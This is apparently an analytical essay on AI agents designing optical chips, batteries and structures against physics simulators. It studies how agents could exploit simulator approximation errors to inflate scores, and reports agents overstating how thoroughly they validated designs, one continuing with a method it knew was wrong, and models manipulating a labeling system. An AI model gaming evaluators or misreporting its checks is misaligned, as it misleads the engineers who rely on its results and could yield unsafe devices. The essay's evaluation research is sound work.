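### Exploiting a known approximation

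Once an evaluator is isolated, the agent controls only the design, but the design can affect the size of the simulator's errors. Momeni and colleagues try to catch bad results with physical and numerical checks, up to 51 in one task. An optical chip without an amplifier can't emit more light than it receives, so the evaluator for many tasks rejects any design whose total output exceeds 101 percent of the input. It also rejects simulations that end before the light inside the device has nearly died away. Other checks detect short circuits, overheating and features too small to manufacture.

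Such checks can catch large violations, like the energy that Sims's creatures gained from nothing, but a small error can pass. One task asks for a crossing between light channels that loses at most 0.04 decibels, or 0.9 percent of the light. Suppose a crossing loses 1.3 percent, but the simulator overstates the transmitted light by 0.5 percentage points. The crossing then appears to lose 0.8 percent, which meets the target, and it passes the check because its outputs still add up to less than the input. GPT-6 Astra's crossing lost 3.2 percent in simulation, so an error this small would not have changed its result, but it would matter for a better designer that came close to the target.

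The final rebuild uses the same physics as the probes, so it can't catch such an error either. On a task to separate four colors of light, GPT-6 Astra's best probe gave 0.31484, and the final evaluation gave 0.314836. This agreement is good evidence that the agent didn't forge the result, but not that the physics was right.

Chi and colleagues claim more than their safeguards justify. They write that an agent in a fast battery-charging task "cannot game the score without actually improving the charging physics", because the simulator's parameters are fixed and its code is read-only. But the simulator is a simplified model. If it treats the battery's temperature as uniform, while the hottest spot in a real cell is 5 °C above the average, an agent could keep the average at the permitted limit and overheat that spot without touching any code. Frontier-Eng also has a charging task with a more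 detailed battery model, and rerunning the simple model's top-scoring solutions on it would be a useful check.

There are few documented cases of language-model agents exploiting physical simulators, and the main results of Frontier-Eng and PhysDesignBench include none. The clearest examples of exploited approximations come from AlphaEvolve's work in mathematics. The nearest case in engineering is the plate with a hole in the study by Starostina and colleagues, where the agents' designs benefited from the errors of a coarse mesh. But one model used its knowledge of this weakness to make its design more reliable, explicitly correcting for the finer mesh that would decide the result.

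The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that exploitation is rare. Neither benchmark builds the winning designs or routinely scores them with an independent simulator, so a successful exploit would look like a good design.

### How agents performed on PhysDesignBench

Momeni and colleagues tested 11 combinations of a language model and agent software. Sixteen of the tasks are open-ended, and ten ask the agent to reproduce a device from a published paper. Each task has a quantity $J$ to minimize, such as lost light, which the benchmark converts into

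$$S = \frac{1}{1+J/c},$$

where $c$ is a reference value. In the reproduction tasks, $c$ is the published device's result, so a score of 0.5 means that the agent matched it. Invalid designs score zero.

GPT-6 Astra had the best average, 0.474. To pass a task, a design had to be valid and come within 5 percent of every performance target. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each passed five of the 26 tasks, and no combination passed more. About 40 percent of final designs for the open-ended tasks were invalid. Every reproduction was valid, but few matched the published performance. Most combinations attempted each task only once, so small differences in rank mean little.

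The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the records of 89 runs and label the agents' mistakes. Sol read 14 open-ended runs by Google's Gemini 4 Argon and found that in half of them the agent had overstated how well it had checked its work. In one, the agent calibrated heaters on a chip in isolation and called the result exact, although the evaluator calculates how all the heat sources warm one another. In another run, the open model GLM 5.3 Flash found a sign error, worked out the correction and then continued with the uncorrected method.

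Nobody has compared these labels with human judgments, and the reviewer found no such validation failures in the 35 reproduction runs it read. In the heater example, the design failed earlier checks, so the effect of the bad calibration is unknown. Still, an agent's statement that it has validated a design is poor evidence by itself. The maker doesn't need that statement for any property that an isolated evaluator computes, but may have only the agent's account for effects that the simulator leaves out.

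Momeni and colleagues caution that a design that passes in simulation may still be hard to fabricate or may behave differently in the laboratory. The share of designs that would work when built could therefore be lower than the pass rate.

### Can simulators keep pace with stronger designers?

One argument for simulators is that persuasive writing doesn't affect their results. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* notes that a language model can write a physically invalid answer as fluently and confidently as a valid one. This may mislead a person who reads the answer, but a finite-element program receives only the geometry. That is an advantage over judges that read text, including many of the helpers in recursive reward modeling. Dharna and colleagues cite work in which language models manipulated a labeling system to make their performance look better.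 Persuasion can still matter if an agent recommends the simulator or explains to its users why a warning is harmless.

AI can also improve the simulators. Agents could repeat a winning design on finer meshes, write manufactured problems to look for bugs, and search for designs on which two simulators disagree. They may also notice suspicious results. By its fourth round, the agent that redesigned the stent was predicting the simulated strain score to within 0.0035, which is less than a new mesh could change it. An agent this accurate could flag any result far from its prediction, as Feldt did when his aircraft problem turned out to be too easy. But the agent had only learned to predict the simulator's output, and measurements are needed to learn how that differs from the behavior of a real stent.

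The opposing argument is that stronger optimizers find more flaws in a simulator, while the experiments that reveal those flaws remain slow. Suppose it takes one failed prototype to reveal each flaw, and three months to build the prototype, test it and correct the simulator. Fixing the four flaws that a weak optimizer can find would then take a year, and fixing the 12 that a stronger one can find would take three years, even if each new search takes only an afternoon. Dharna and colleagues argue that large models trained on internet data can "supercharge existing failure modes", though their evidence consists of selected anecdotes.

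Better designers may also depend more on small simulator errors. Chi and colleagues ran an open model for 500 rounds on each of their tasks and found that improvements shrank roughly in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ counts the improvements so far. If the first improvement is 20 percent, the tenth is about 2 percent. An error of 2 percentage points in comparing two designs would hardly matter for the first improvement but could account for all of the tenth.

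However, a maker who simulates a billion brackets and sells one design needs to test only that design, and a single test will expose any exploit that affects what the test measures. The maker can also build several dissimilar top-scoring designs at once. If four prototypes reveal four different flaws in each round, the engineers can fix 12 flaws in nine months instead of three years. Testing prototypes this way is practical for brackets and many molecules, but much less so for a gravitational-wave detector or a part whose failure takes years to appear, such as a bracket that slowly cracks under vibration.

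So the speed of simulation matters less than whether someone can test the winning designs before people rely on them. Testing will reveal the failures, although a stronger designer may waste more prototypes. If testing isn't possible, a stronger designer makes the simulated score harder to trust unless the simulator also improves.

Researchers could test whether simulators are keeping up with AI models by building designs from weaker and stronger models for the same task and comparing each design's simulated improvement over a conventional device with its measured improvement. If simulation error accounts for a larger share of the simulated improvement as the models get better, the simulators are falling behind.
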